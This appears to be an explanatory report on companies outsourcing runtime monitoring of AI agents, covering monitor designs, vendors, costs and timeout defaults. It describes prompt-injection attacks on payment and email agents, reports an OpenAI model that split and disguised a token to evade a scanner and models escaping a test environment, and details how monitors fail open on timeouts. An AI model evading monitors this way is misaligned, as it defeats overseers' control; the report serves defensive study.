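# Outsourcing the Runtime Monitoring of AI Agents to External Vendors

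## What is bought when a company outsources the monitoring of its AI agents?

In outsourced agent monitoring, a company (the buyer) pays an outside firm (the vendor) to watch the AI agents the company runs and, in many cases, to block actions before they take effect. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as sending email or changing a database.

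A wholesaler's accounts department might use an AI agent to read incoming invoices and pay the valid ones. When an invoice arrives, the model requests the email attachment, looks up the supplier in the ledger, compares the amount with the purchase order and then requests a bank transfer. Each of these requests to an outside program is a tool call. To request the transfer, the model only produces a short structured message with the name of the tool and the values to use (payee, account number, amount), and ordinary software reads the message and makes the transfer. Most monitoring products work between the message and the transfer.

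A fraudster could divert a payment without breaking into any system. An invoice might contain a line, in white letters on a white page, telling the agent that the supplier has a new bank account. Security specialists call this a prompt injection. Ordinary access controls would not stop it, because the agent has permission both to read invoices and to pay them. Kunal Anand, chief product officer of the network security firm F5, describes the same trick using an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation. "A perfectly valid request can still be the wrong action," Anand wrote in a post quoted in *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (Otto, 2026).

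### Checking before the action and reviewing after it

A runtime monitor is a system that examines an agent's actions while the agent works and can block them or raise an alert. In an inline check, an action such as a money transfer can't go through until the monitor has checked it. A log review happens after the money has been sent, but the reviewer can see everything the agent did leading up to the transfer.

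That wider view matters because a series of permitted actions can add up to one that is forbidden. The research firm Forrester, in *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, gives the example of a company that caps each transaction at $1,000. Its agent receives a request to pay $5,000 and makes five transfers of $1,000. Each transfer passes the check, so the full amount is paid despite the cap. An inline check can catch this only if it keeps track of earlier tool calls. One method Forrester describes ties each payment to an invoice number and allows only one payment per number, which works without knowing what the agent was planning.

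Many products therefore combine the two. Riley (2026), in *Arcjet launches runtime security to track and control AI agents in production*, describes a service that checks each action against the buyer's policy before it runs and verifies the result afterwards. The service also joins the records of separate sessions into one history that an investigator can go through step by step. A buyer could use the service to cap the refunds an agent pays out, and could change the cap without releasing a new version of its application.

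### Four ways to arrange it

A company that wants a runtime monitor has four main options. They differ in who holds the data about the agent's actions, who decides whether an action may go ahead, and who controls the enforcement point, the component that allows or blocks the action.

| Arrangement | Data on the agent's actions | Decision | Enforcement point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own monitor | Company | Company | Company |
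| Vendor software on the company's servers | Company | Vendor's rules and models, which the company runs and adjusts | Company |
| Hosted monitor | Vendor receives a copy | Vendor, under policies that the company sets | Usually the company or its agent platform, sometimes the vendor |
| Monitor of the agent platform | Platform supplier | Platform supplier, under the company's settings | Platform supplier |

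A company that builds its own monitor can start from free software. Agent Security Index's *Agent runtime security & posture* (2026), a directory of products, includes NVIDIA OpenShell, which is free and runs each agent in a sealed-off environment. A policy file sets which files and network addresses the agent can reach, and the software logs every request it allows or refuses. The company keeps everything in-house, except that if the monitor uses a rented AI model to judge the agent's actions, the model's supplier receives the text being judged.

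Vendor software that runs on the company's own servers suits organisations that cannot send their data outside. F5 built its AI Security Platform to run on a customer's premises, including on "air-gapped" networks, which have no connection to the internet. The vendor supplies its expertise through the software and updates, but the company's own staff still have to keep the system running.

With a hosted monitor, the vendor runs the system on its own or rented servers and sells it as a service. This is the arrangement in which data, decision and enforcement are most often split between different parties. For example, Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, can ask an outside monitor for a verdict before an agent uses a tool. Microsoft explains to developers that Copilot Studio then invokes or skips the tool accordingly. When the monitor comes from the start-up Zenity, Zenity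 makes the decision and Microsoft's platform carries it out. The buyer, whose money is at stake in the invoice example, takes no part in either step at the time. The buyer consents during set-up, when, under Zenity's instructions, its administrator ticks a box that allows Copilot Studio to share data with the monitoring firm.

The vendor receives much more than the action itself. According to Microsoft, the data includes the user's prompt and chat history, the tool's details and input values, and the identity of the agent and the user. Not every vendor uses all of it. Pangea, which also makes a monitor for Copilot Studio, analyses only the tool's name and inputs but receives the conversation in the same request, so a buyer that asks only what the monitor analyses will underestimate what the vendor receives.

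Some hosted products also take over enforcement. Obsidian Security, another vendor in the directory, can either send its decisions to a gateway that the customer operates or route tool calls through its own checkpoint. Arcjet, by contrast, lets some of the work and data stay with the customer. Riley reports that some of its controls, such as the detection of personal data, run entirely inside the customer's own process, and that customers can keep the audit records in storage they manage. The label "hosted" is therefore a poor guide to where the data sits, which has to be determined for each function from the contract and the technical set-up.

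The last option is to have the supplier of the agent platform do the monitoring. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft (2026) offers its own security product, Defender, which allows or blocks each action before it runs. This involves no additional company and sends the data nowhere new. However, the same supplier then provides the agent, judges its behaviour and enforces the judgement, so the buyer gets no second opinion.

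### The market in late 2026

In November 2026, Agent Security Index counted 24 products that find a company's AI agents, monitor them as they run and enforce policy. Three were open source or had an open-source edition, and the other 21 were commercial. The count roughly indicates the size of the field but is little evidence of quality. The directory's staff check each entry against the vendor's website or another public source, but they still list their own laboratory results as pending even for prominent products such as Cisco's and CrowdStrike's.

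The products differ most in where they operate. Cisco AI Defense enforces its rules from the network, and APERION Smartflow sits between agents and the models and tools they call. CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian works largely on the machines where agents run, with connections to coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. Zenity connects to agent platforms. A monitor's position limits what it can detect and do. A device on the network path can detect a payment request but may not be able to identify the invoice that prompted it, while a monitor that depends on a platform can only do what the platform permits. Vendors also sell scanners that look for unregistered agents, and testing services that attack an agent before it goes into use. Neither is a runtime monitor, though sales material tends to blur the distinction.

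Forrester sorts the products by what they control. Some grant or refuse access to individual tools. Others inspect the agent's plan before it starts work, or stop a run when the agent's behaviour departs from an expected pattern. Forrester considers cases like the five transfers "currently unsolved". It finds that no single vendor governs agents from end to end and advises combining several controls, so outsourcing will probably involve more than one vendor, or one vendor that has bought several others.

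The second possibility is quickly becoming reality. Between September 2025 and early December 2026, five security firms announced purchases of a total of ten start-ups, although not all ten made monitors. Company statements document the earlier deals. In September 2025, CrowdStrike (2025) announced its purchase of Pangea, and F5 announced its plan to buy CalypsoAI. In April 2026, Palo Alto Networks (2026) completed its purchase of Koi, which secures coding agents on employees' computers. The trade press is the source for the rest. Channel Insider's *Cybersecurity M&A Targets AI Agents and Browser Security* covers Check Point's purchases of Cyata, Cyclops and Rotate early in 2026, and SecurityInfoWatch's *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security* (August 2026) covers Fortinet's purchase of Virtue AI.

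The sums rose towards the end of the year. On November 3 CrowdStrike disclosed plans to buy Fiddler AI, which filters prompts and outputs while agents run, and Dreadnode, which simulates attacks on them. Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, cites the Wall Street Journal for the combined price of $495 million and puts Fiddler's share at about four-fifths. Three weeks later CrowdStrike agreed to buy the network security firm Zscaler for $43.9 billion in shares, partly to gain a bigger role in securing AI agents, according to Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion*.

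F5's agreement to buy Zenity, announced on December 3 for about $700 million, is smaller but more instructive. F5's equipment sits in the path of the traffic and can block requests, but F5 does not know what the agent is meant to be doing. Zenity does, but can enforce only as far as each platform lets it. The deal, which still needs regulatory approval, would combine the two capabilities in one company. Otto also reports a planned feedback loop in which data from the traffic that F5 sees will train Zenity's models of agent behaviour. Buyers would then be supplying the vendor with training data as well as fees. A company that picked Zenity because it was a small independent specialist would become a customer of a large infrastructure firm.

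### Do the AI laboratories buy it?

OpenAI appears to monitor its own agents. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), which mentions no outside vendor, describes a model built to work alone for long periods that found ways around its restrictions during internal use. In one case, a scanner blocked the model after detecting an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together while the program ran. OpenAI paused access to the model and created a monitor that reviews the whole session and can halt it while the user takes a closer look.

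By October, OpenAI was describing a layered monitoring system in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The bottom layer is probes that read signals inside the model, followed by AI reviewers and automated investigations, and finally people who respond. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, again treats close monitoring of internal use as the company's own task.

There is thus no public evidence that OpenAI pays an outside firm to monitor its agents at runtime. Whether Anthropic, Google and the other leading laboratories do so is an open question. The lack of evidence proves little, since companies seldom disclose their security vendors. Channel Insider reports that in March 2026 OpenAI announced a deal to buy a company in this market, Promptfoo, a start-up whose technology addresses prompt injection.

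OpenAI can read signals inside its models because it owns them, but a company that rents its model through an online service generally can't, whether it builds a monitor or buys one. OpenAI's example may therefore not apply to the wholesaler.

### An older business: managed security

Companies paid outsiders to watch for trouble long before AI agents existed. In the mid to late 1990s, internet service providers began selling companies firewalls, devices that filter traffic between a private network and the internet, and managed them over a dial-up line for an extra fee. By early 1997, the American telephone company US West was selling a service in which it owned the firewalls and ran them from its own site, so customers had nothing to install. Companies that outsource the monitoring of AI agents face much the same choice between running software on their own servers and using a hosted monitor.

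In August 1999 the cryptographer Bruce Schneier founded Counterpane Internet Security. Its main product was round-the-clock monitoring, in which analysts watched customers' networks remotely and responded to threats. The British telecoms group BT bought the company in 2006. Firms like Counterpane, which monitor and manage other organisations' computer security for a fee, are called managed security service providers (MSSPs).

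Direct evidence about vendors of agent monitoring is still scarce, and the closest comparison with a long record is managed security service providers (MSSPs). Like the vendor of a hosted monitor, an MSSP has remote access to its customers' systems and serves many customers at once, often with the same tools and staff. Most importantly, both sell judgement, since the customer relies on someone else to tell a real threat from noise and cannot easily check whether they did it well. In both cases, customers remain responsible for their own security even after they outsource the monitoring.

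Agent monitoring differs from the work of MSSPs in speed and volume. An analyst at Counterpane had time to look into an alert and call the customer. Microsoft expects an outside monitor to answer Copilot Studio within one second, and Fiddler says it adds less than 80 milliseconds to the requests it reviews, which is too fast for a person to review them. If a buyer has 1,000 agents that each make one tool call a minute, the monitor has to make 1.44 million decisions a day. At thirty seconds each, people would need 12,000 hours, or 1,500 eight-hour shifts, to make them. Software has to make nearly all of these decisions, while people write the rules and look into the few cases that the software passes on. Findings about the access, contracts and incentives of MSSPs should therefore apply reasonably well to agent monitoring, but findings about how well their analysts spotted attacks hardly apply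 at all.

A vendor monitoring AI agents also needs to know more about the buyer's business than an MSSP did. MSSPs mostly looked for intruders, and an attack on one customer often resembled an attack on the next, so experience with many networks was worth paying for. The same is true of prompt injections, up to a point. But the wholesaler's agent is an insider with valid permissions, and whether it should send $4,800 to an unfamiliar account depends on a purchase order and perhaps on a phone call with the supplier. The vendor can't judge that payment well unless the buyer has explained its business well.

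## Why do companies buy this monitoring instead of running it themselves?

The wholesaler in the invoice example has good reasons to pay a vendor for monitoring, even though it knows its suppliers better than any vendor does and its own programmers could write a check on payments. If a fraudulent invoice arrives at three o'clock on a Sunday morning, the vendor has staff at work who can look into the payment that the monitor has held. They may have seen the same hidden instruction in another customer's invoices the day before. They also use detection software that the wholesaler could not have afforded to develop. And because they haven't promised the finance director that the agent will be running by the end of the quarter, they have less reason to overlook a problem.

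The evidence for these advantages is uneven. Surveys show fairly clearly that companies lack security staff, but it is much less certain that a vendor with many customers detects more attacks. Nobody appears to have published a comparison between companies that outsource agent monitoring and companies that do it themselves.

### Scarce staff and the night shift

Companies that outsource security mostly do so because they can't find skilled staff. In a survey reported in BetaNews' *Skills gap leads enterprises to outsource cybersecurity*, 60% of them lacked the skills internally and 48% could not recruit suitable candidates. Companies that kept the work in-house mainly wanted to use skills they already had, according to Digitalisation World's *UK businesses set to outsource security operations*, which appears to draw on the same survey. Larger organisations also struggle with the shortage.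 Evolution Systems' *“Budget Isn’t the Problem” Says 2026 Cyberthreat Defense Report* describes a survey by the research firm CyberEdge of 1,200 security decision-makers at organisations with more than 500 employees, who ranked a shortage of skilled staff as the biggest barrier to good defence and lack of budget as the smallest.

Much of the other survey evidence comes from security vendors. Logicalis' *From shortage to strength* (2026), a brochure for managed security services, cites a figure that 40% of organisations struggle to keep their best people. In *Addressing the cybersecurity skills shortage in SMBs*, Adam concludes from a Sophos-commissioned survey of 5,000 IT and security professionals that smaller organisations feel the skills shortage most. In RADICL's *DIB Cybersecurity Maturity Report 2025*, a survey of the American defence industry, the top reason for outsourcing was access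 to advanced tools, followed by the cost of an in-house team. The general pattern is believable because buyers give similar answers elsewhere, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

AI adds to the shortage. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and that only 24% of those had any security practices to manage its risks. A company can fill that gap faster by hiring a vendor than by recruiting staff, although nobody, including vendors, has monitored AI agents for long.

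*Challenges towards Building an effective Cyber Security Operations Centre* (2022) gives staffing the night shift as one of the two main reasons for outsourcing, alongside expertise, since most client organisations work from nine to five. A week has 168 hours, so a company needs 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks to keep one person on duty around the clock, and more to cover holidays.

Round-the-clock staffing matters less for agent monitoring, because the software works as well at night as by day. People only have to review the cases it holds back and fix it when it breaks. A wholesaler that can leave a held payment until Monday doesn't need staff on nights and weekends, but a company whose agents change live databases at the weekend probably does.

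### Does a vendor that sees more attacks detect more of them?

An attacker who has fooled one company's agent will try the same trick on others. A vendor that spots the trick once can update its detector for every customer, while a company that monitors its own agents learns only from attacks on itself. *Build vs Buy for Guardrails*, a post on the practitioner blog tianpan.co, similarly argues that a vendor is likely to be better at filtering common kinds of harmful content "because they see more traffic", but it gives no measurements.

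If the argument is right, commercial hosted detectors should outperform those a company can download and run. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers. The study had a grant from the UK AI Security Institute and no authors from guardrail vendors. The leaders on prompt injection were Lakera Guard, a commercial service, and PIGuard, a free model that companies can run on their own servers. Lakera Guard caught 95.6% of attacks and wrongly flagged 14.4% of harmless texts, while PIGuard caught 92.1% and wrongly flagged 0.3%. The difference in detection rates was not statistically significant.

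At these rates, if 10,000 invoices arrived in a day and ten contained an attack, either product would catch nine or ten of the attacks. But Lakera Guard would also stop about 1,440 harmless invoices, and PIGuard about 30. Lakera Guard ran at its default setting, so a buyer might be able to reduce its false alarms by changing that setting.

This is only one pair of products. Waibl and colleagues tested single texts from two public collections, which either developer could have used for training, and did not test agents at work or real customer traffic. Their results leave open whether shared data helps, but they do show that a buyer can't assume a hosted detector is better than a free one.

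Rankings also change quickly. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) found that general AI models with a one-line instruction beat all five specialised products tested. GPT-4 scored 0.926 overall and Lakera Guard 0.810. Four of the five products were open source, so the result is of little use for comparing hosted detectors with self-run ones. By 2026 specialised filters matched general models on harmful content. No general model caught more than 69.2% of prompt injections, though Waibl and colleagues had asked those models to look for harm, not injections. Someone therefore has to keep testing and replacing detectors, and a vendor can do this for all its customers at once. A vendor can also change its detector without telling customers, so tianpan.co advises buyers to run a fixed set of their own test cases through the service on a schedule.

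Companies can run their own detectors without using large or expensive models. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), small classifiers built on older language models matched or beat more expensive defences, both open and closed, at recognising attempts to trick a model.

*ToolSafe* (2026), the closest test to agent monitoring, measured how well various models judge individual tool calls. It compared general models such as GPT-4o with models built for safety checks. It included no commercial hosted monitors, so a buyer can't use it to learn whether Zenity or Arcjet stops more bad payments than a downloaded model.

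### Fixed costs

Much of the cost of monitoring AI agents comes before the first agent starts work and is about the same for five agents as for five hundred. A vendor can divide that cost among its customers. *A Game Theoretic Economics Framework to understanding Information Security Oursourcing Market* quotes figures on the saving from Counterpane, an early managed security provider. Counterpane claimed that a company would spend $1 million to $1.2 million a year to watch the same information itself, while Counterpane's average contracts cost $40,000 to $150,000. Counterpane called this 4% to 10% of the in-house cost, but its figures give a range of 3% to 15%. That is still a large saving if the seller's estimate of the in-house cost is right.

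Much of Counterpane's advantage came from sharing analysts, and agent monitoring uses far fewer analysts per decision. The computing is also cheap. Waibl and colleagues put the cost of running PIGuard at about two cents per 1,000 texts. A company with 1,000 busy agents might need 1.44 million checks a day, which would cost roughly $10,000 a year. Tianpan.co estimates that larger self-run systems cost $0.20 to $0.80 per 1,000 requests, which would be about $105,000 to $420,000 a year at the same volume.

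Engineers' time is the bigger fixed cost. The blog tianpan.co describes building in-house as what looks like a six-month detour from the company's real product. It puts connecting a vendor's service at a few minutes, but estimates about two engineer-weeks to do it carefully, with a written fallback and regular tests. That is still a large saving for a small buyer. The saving shrinks as traffic grows, since vendors usually charge by volume, and at some point the company's own system becomes cheaper.

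The vendor can't spread every cost across its customers. The same prompt injection detector works equally well for all of them, but someone has to write separate rules for each buyer, such as which of the wholesaler's suppliers may change their bank details. Contracts also cost money, especially the clauses on who bears which loss.

### A watcher from outside the team

A team that has spent months building an agent wants to see it used, but a strict monitor slows the agent down and interrupts it. If the same team owns the monitor, it may loosen the checks without meaning to. As the blog tianpan.co describes it, engineers treat the monitor as just another prompt, test it mainly on ordinary cases and edit it whenever a customer complains, until nobody can reconstruct the policy it enforces. The blog recommends giving the monitor a separate owner and separate test cases, including some that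 the agent's developers never see. A company with enough staff can do this without buying monitoring from a vendor.

Vendors make a related argument about the suppliers of AI models. In *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026), Victor Wieczorek of the security firm GuidePoint says, "We can't necessarily expect them to police themselves." The article followed a series of incidents, including one in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of the AI platform Hugging Face. Vendors argue that if companies with large safety teams can lose control of agents, companies without such teams need help. Wieczorek and the others Alspach interviewed sell such help. Alspach notes that the incidents happened under test conditions unlike ordinary business use, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced.

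Monitoring by an outside vendor is less independent than it appears. The buyer sets the policies, and the person who sets them may well be the manager who wants the agent running. If that manager can call the vendor and have a threshold raised, the monitoring isn't really independent. The vendor also has a reason to agree to such requests, because it wants the contract renewed.

In-house monitoring does not guarantee full coverage either, even with OpenAI's resources. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which staff of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found gaps in the coverage of the system OpenAI was using to monitor its own agents as of July 21, 2026. A company can invite outsiders to test its monitor this way and still run it itself.

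### Do companies that outsource suffer less harm?

No such comparison exists for agents, so the nearest evidence comes from ordinary IT security. Liu, Huang and Lucas (2017), in *IT Centralization, Security Outsourcing, and Cybersecurity Breaches*, studied 505 American universities and colleges over four years. Those that outsourced their information security were less likely to suffer a breach. The result held after a statistical correction for self-selection, since institutions that choose to outsource may already differ from the rest, for instance in wealth.

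The best independent evidence for outsourcing comes from a conference paper. *Centralized IT Decision Making and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Liu, Huang and Lucas, 2020), a journal article by the same researchers on an almost identical sample, is about centralised decision-making instead, so the outsourcing result is best treated as preliminary.

Sophos reports much larger effects, in research it paid for and that supports a service it sells. Its *Quantifying ROI* covers 282 insurance claims after cyberattacks on 232 organisations with 50 to 3,000 employees. The survey firm Vanson Bourne sorted the organisations by the protection they had at the time. TechMoran's *Sophos: MDR Dramatically Cuts Insurance Payouts* gives the size of the claims, and IT Europa gives the recovery times.

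| Protection at the time of the attack | Typical claim | Fully running again within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service, in which a vendor's staff watch and respond | $75,000 | 47% |
| Detection and response tools without a managed service | $500,000 | 27% |
| Protective software on computers only | $3 million | 18% |

In the top two rows, organisations that had detection tools but no managed service claimed nearly seven times as much as those whose vendor did the monitoring. A gap that wide probably reflects differences between the organisations as well as the service. All of them had suffered an attack and made a claim, so the figures also can't show whether a managed service makes attacks less frequent.

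Other research is less favourable to outsourcing or hard to interpret. *The Data Security Paradox*, Rice Business' summary of work by Ravi Sen and Sharad Borle, warns that outsourcing can leave data more exposed, but it offers this as an explanation for another finding and reports no measured effect of outsourcing. *The Roles of IT Strategies and Security Investments* (Li, Yoo and Kettinger, 2021) found that security spending reduced breaches in less digitalised American hospitals and increased them in highly digitalised ones. One possible reason for the increase is that hospitals that look harder for breaches find more of them, which would complicate any study that counts breaches.

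Little of this applies directly to agents, because an agent may send the wholesaler's money in a single tool call before any analyst has seen the call.

### What the buyer gives up

Vendors know less than their customers about what is normal for each business. tianpan.co advises companies to build their own checks for things a vendor won't know, such as internal account formats and whether an agent may make a particular tool call. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system in commercial use whose developers ran all the monitoring themselves. They first tried models from OpenAI and Anthropic, then chose open models on their own servers, mainly to control speed. One model checks all the agents, and each agent has a written description of its purpose.

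That design weakens the objection somewhat, because the local knowledge is in the written descriptions, which a vendor's model could read just as well. But the buyer's staff must write those descriptions and update them whenever an agent's job changes, so outsourcing saves less work than the sales material suggests.

In-house skill is harder to protect. Staff who no longer look at alerts get less practice in telling a real attack from a harmless oddity, and after a few years they may be unable to judge the vendor's work or take it back. Avasant's *IT Security Outsourcing Rises with the Tide of Breaches* argues that a company still needs its own highly skilled people after it outsources network security, because nearly every IT task involves security. There is little evidence that skill fades. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people who work in security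 operations centres, in which over-reliance on AI tools was a central concern. The interviews were about AI models rather than vendors, and they did not measure any loss of skill. Many companies already limit the risk by outsourcing the monitoring but handling incidents themselves, which gives their staff regular practice.

Sensitive records also leave the company. To check the wholesaler's payments, a hosted monitor may receive supplier names, prices and bank details, which a competitor or thief would want. Managers seem undecided about such risks. In *Managerial Insights on Investment Strategy in Cybersecurity* (2025), most respondents placed outsourced security near the middle of a seven-point scale between safe and risky, with loss of control as a main worry. Petri's *Mid-Market Organisations Shift Cybersecurity In-House Amid Rising Costs and Vendor Distrust* reports that some medium-sized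 British organisations are taking security work back, based on a survey of 1,236 people by Advania, which sells IT services.

### A small firm and a large bank

Company size affects the answer more than anything else. DSIT and the Home Office asked 2,112 British businesses these questions in late 2025.

| | Micro (1–9 staff) | Small (10–49) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
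| Have an external cyber security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |
| Trained staff in security in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Review the security risks of direct suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |

The top row counts any outside security provider, so it is only a rough guide to monitoring. DSIT and the Home Office suggest that large businesses may rely more on their own experts.

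A firm with 20 employees, five agents and no security staff can't realistically build its own monitor. In small British businesses, the person most responsible for security is most often a general office manager. Such a firm can buy monitoring from a vendor, use the monitor that comes with its agent platform, or go without. The arguments from expertise and fixed costs apply in full, and the firm has no in-house skill to lose. The monitor's independence matters less, because the owner who wants the agent running also bears the loss if the agent pays a fraudster.

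The weak point is supervision of the vendor. Small businesses outsource more than large ones but are less than half as likely to review their suppliers' security. The owner can partly make up for this with a few strict rules, such as no payment to a new bank account until someone has phoned the supplier. That rule would stop the invoice fraud even if the vendor's detector missed it.

A large bank with thousands of agents has less reason to outsource its monitoring. It already employs security staff around the clock, and can spread the cost of a monitor over its own agents. It can put the monitor under a risk department that does not answer to the teams building the agents. Its payment histories show what is normal for each customer better than any vendor's data could, and they are also the records it least wants to send out. The bank needs outside help only to learn about attacks on other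 companies, and it can get that by buying detection software to run on its own servers, while still deciding on each payment itself. Outsourcing the whole job would save little on staff, because the bank would still need people who understand its agents well enough to tell the vendor what to stop.

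## How does a hosted monitor check an action, and what happens when it does not answer?

In Microsoft Copilot Studio, an outside monitor has one second to check each tool call an agent plans to make. If the monitor replies "block", the action doesn't happen. If it doesn't reply, the action normally goes ahead. Some other products block the action when the monitor doesn't reply. A company whose agents make many tool calls will notice the difference, because even a reliable vendor will leave many of them unanswered.

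### A suspicious email

Microsoft explains the interface to developers with the example of an agent asked to send an email. A user tells the agent to email the customer and, when the agent asks which one, answers John Doe. The agent looks up John Doe's address with one tool, then proposes to use another, "Send email", with his address in the "to" field and hacker@evil.com in the BCC field. The attacker would receive a copy without the customer knowing. Microsoft doesn't explain how the attacker's address got there, but a prompt injection in something the agent had read could have caused it.

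Copilot Studio holds the email back and sends the vendor one message about it.

| What the message contains | In the email example |
|---|---|
| The user's request and the recent chat | "Send an email to the customer", and the exchange about John Doe |
| Results of earlier tool calls | The customer's address |
| The agent's reason for choosing the tool | The user wants to notify the customer |
| The tool's name, description and parameters | "Send email", which takes a "to" and a BCC address |
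| The values the agent wants to use | The customer's address and the attacker's |
| Identifiers | Codes for the agent, the user, the conversation, the step and the buyer's tenant (its separate account within Microsoft's service) |

The vendor's reply needs only a single value, block or don't block, but it can also include a code, an explanation and technical details. In the example, the vendor blocks the call and cites a noncompliant address in the BCC field. According to Microsoft's setup instructions, Copilot Studio then stops the agent and tells the user that it has blocked the message. Copilot Studio also records every exchange in an audit log, so the buyer can see the verdicts without requesting them from the vendor.

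The verdict applies to the whole call, so the vendor can't delete the BCC address and let the rest of the email go. This limit also affects rules that mask data such as card numbers. According to CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, a guide to connecting the company's monitor, a buyer can write such a rule, but on this interface it only reports what it finds and lets the request through. The card numbers therefore leave the buyer's company unmasked.

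Some platforms let the monitor do more than allow or deny an action. Cursor's *Hooks*, a guide to adding checks to the coding agent Cursor, describes checks that can replace the values in a tool call and can send the agent an explanation when they deny one. The explanation usually helps, because the agent can correct a mistake and continue. But it also gives an agent that keeps trying to get past the monitor a hint about what to avoid next time. A blocked token alone was enough for OpenAI's long-running model to start looking for a way around the scanner.

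### More data than the monitor reads

Microsoft says buyers can't choose which of these fields to share, and advises them to turn the feature on only if they are comfortable with the data sharing. The vendor may also store the data in another region, under its own policies.

Copilot Studio sends the recent chat and tool results with each new tool call, so the vendor quickly accumulates data. If the wholesaler's agent makes 50 tool calls while working through a batch of invoices, the vendor receives 50 messages, which together could contain most of what the agent read and did.

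Like Pangea, CrowdStrike analyses only the tool's name and the values. However, its logs also include the user's latest message and the conversation history, unless the buyer chooses to log only metadata. An attacker who broke into the vendor's systems could therefore find conversations that were never used to reach a verdict.

In other respects the vendor's access is narrow. The application that CrowdStrike asks the buyer to approve requests permission only to sign users in and read their profiles. CrowdStrike can't use it to check the company's mailbox for earlier emails to the BCC address. That protects the buyer, but the monitor has to judge the action using only what Copilot Studio sends it.

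### One second to decide

The one-second limit affects what kind of monitor a vendor can offer. tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* puts a simple detector of attacks on the model at 15 to 40 milliseconds and a dedicated classifier usually below 90. Larger models that judge a text by reasoning about it take longer, and queues and start-up add further delay. Real services can also be slower than the detector inside them. In cdot65's *Design Decisions*, notes by a developer who connected Palo Alto Networks' scanner Prisma AIRS to a coding tool, one call to the scanner takes about 600 milliseconds. That would leave a vendor on Microsoft's interface about 400 milliseconds to spare.

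A monitor's average response time is a poor guide to how often it will miss the time limit, because it is the slowest calls that miss it. A model that reads a long conversation closely will take longest on complicated cases, which may well be the ones that most need a verdict.

If the monitor doesn't answer in time, the enforcement point must either let the action proceed (fail open) or stop it (fail closed). The vendor can't make this choice at that moment, because nothing has arrived from it. On Microsoft's interface, Copilot Studio controls which happens, so a buyer that reads only the vendor's contract won't learn which applies.

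Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what Copilot Studio does when a monitor does not answer in time. At the launch in September 2025, Microsoft explained that the agent proceeds if it receives no answer. Two months later, an independent analyst's report, *Defender for Cloud Apps Helps Protect Copilot Studio Agents* (Miller, 2025), described the same behaviour. By February 2026, Microsoft's setup instructions included a setting, "Set error behavior", for when the monitor answers late or returns an error. By default the agent continues, but an administrator can choose to block instead. However, according to a note further down the same page, the tool runs as planned if no decision arrives within one second. According to Microsoft's page for developers as of June 2026, a late answer also counts as "allow", and the page does not mention the setting.

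As of November 2026, the most recent account is CrowdStrike's, which tells customers that after one second without an answer, Copilot Studio allows or blocks the action, depending on how the buyer has configured it. Microsoft probably added this setting and forgot to update the older sentences. A buyer whose agents move money should still test the setting.

A procedure that judeper published on GitHub includes one such test. The tester switches off the monitor's endpoint, asks an agent to use a tool and checks whether the action goes through. A buyer can't switch off its vendor's servers, but it can connect a test environment to a small server of its own and switch that off. The buyer should also try a server that answers after two seconds, because a dead server may cause an immediate error, and Microsoft's pages are inconsistent about late answers. Palo Alto Networks' *Configure SaaS Agent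 Security as an External Threat Detection System* includes a simpler check, a harmless phrase that always produces a block. This confirms that the connection works but doesn't test what happens when it breaks.

### Defaults in other products

Coding agents let outside software check their actions through hooks, which are programs or web services that the agent consults at fixed points in its work. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a hook can send each tool call to a vendor's web address. If the hook fails, Claude Code carries on by default. A setting can make it block the action instead, but only in version 2.1.295 or later, so a company should check the versions on its developers' machines before relying on it.

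Claude Code also waits far longer than Copilot Studio, with a default limit of 600 seconds for such a hook. This gives a slow vendor plenty of time to answer, but a vendor whose server accepts messages and never replies could hold up each call for ten minutes, after which the call would go ahead unchecked. Fifty such calls made one after another would take more than eight hours.

Cursor also fails open when a hook crashes, times out or returns a reply that Cursor can't read, unless the buyer changes the setting for that hook. In *beforeShellExecution hook*, a report on Cursor's user forum, a customer used a script to try to stop the agent from uploading code. The script returned "deny", but the reply contained a formatting error, so Cursor ran the command. Cursor acknowledged in a reply that for security hooks, "fail-open behavior is the wrong default".

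AISIX, a gateway that sits between applications and the models and tools they use, can pass content to outside services such as Lakera Guard and act on their verdicts. Before version 0.11.0, AISIX let a request through when the outside service didn't respond. It now blocks both requests and responses by default, according to *Guardrail Behavior*, the gateway's documentation. If a buyer chooses to fail open instead, AISIX records each unchecked request and the cause. Companies that never chose a setting have reason to check it after upgrading, because their agents will now stop when the vendor's service doesn't respond.

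| Product | Default when no valid answer arrives | Where the buyer can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio | Action goes ahead | One setting for each environment |
| Claude Code with a web hook | Action goes ahead | Each hook |
| Cursor | Action goes ahead | Each hook |
| AISIX, from version 0.11.0 | Request or response stops | Each check |
| cdot65's plugin for Prisma AIRS | Action stops | One setting for the plugin |

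The last row comes from cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide*, which covers a plugin that fails closed. The same developer's link between Prisma AIRS and a coding tool uses the same scanner but fails open. cdot65 explains, "Blocking a developer's workflow due to infrastructure issues is unacceptable." The scanner itself doesn't make either default right, and the developer was weighing how disruptive it would be to interrupt different people.

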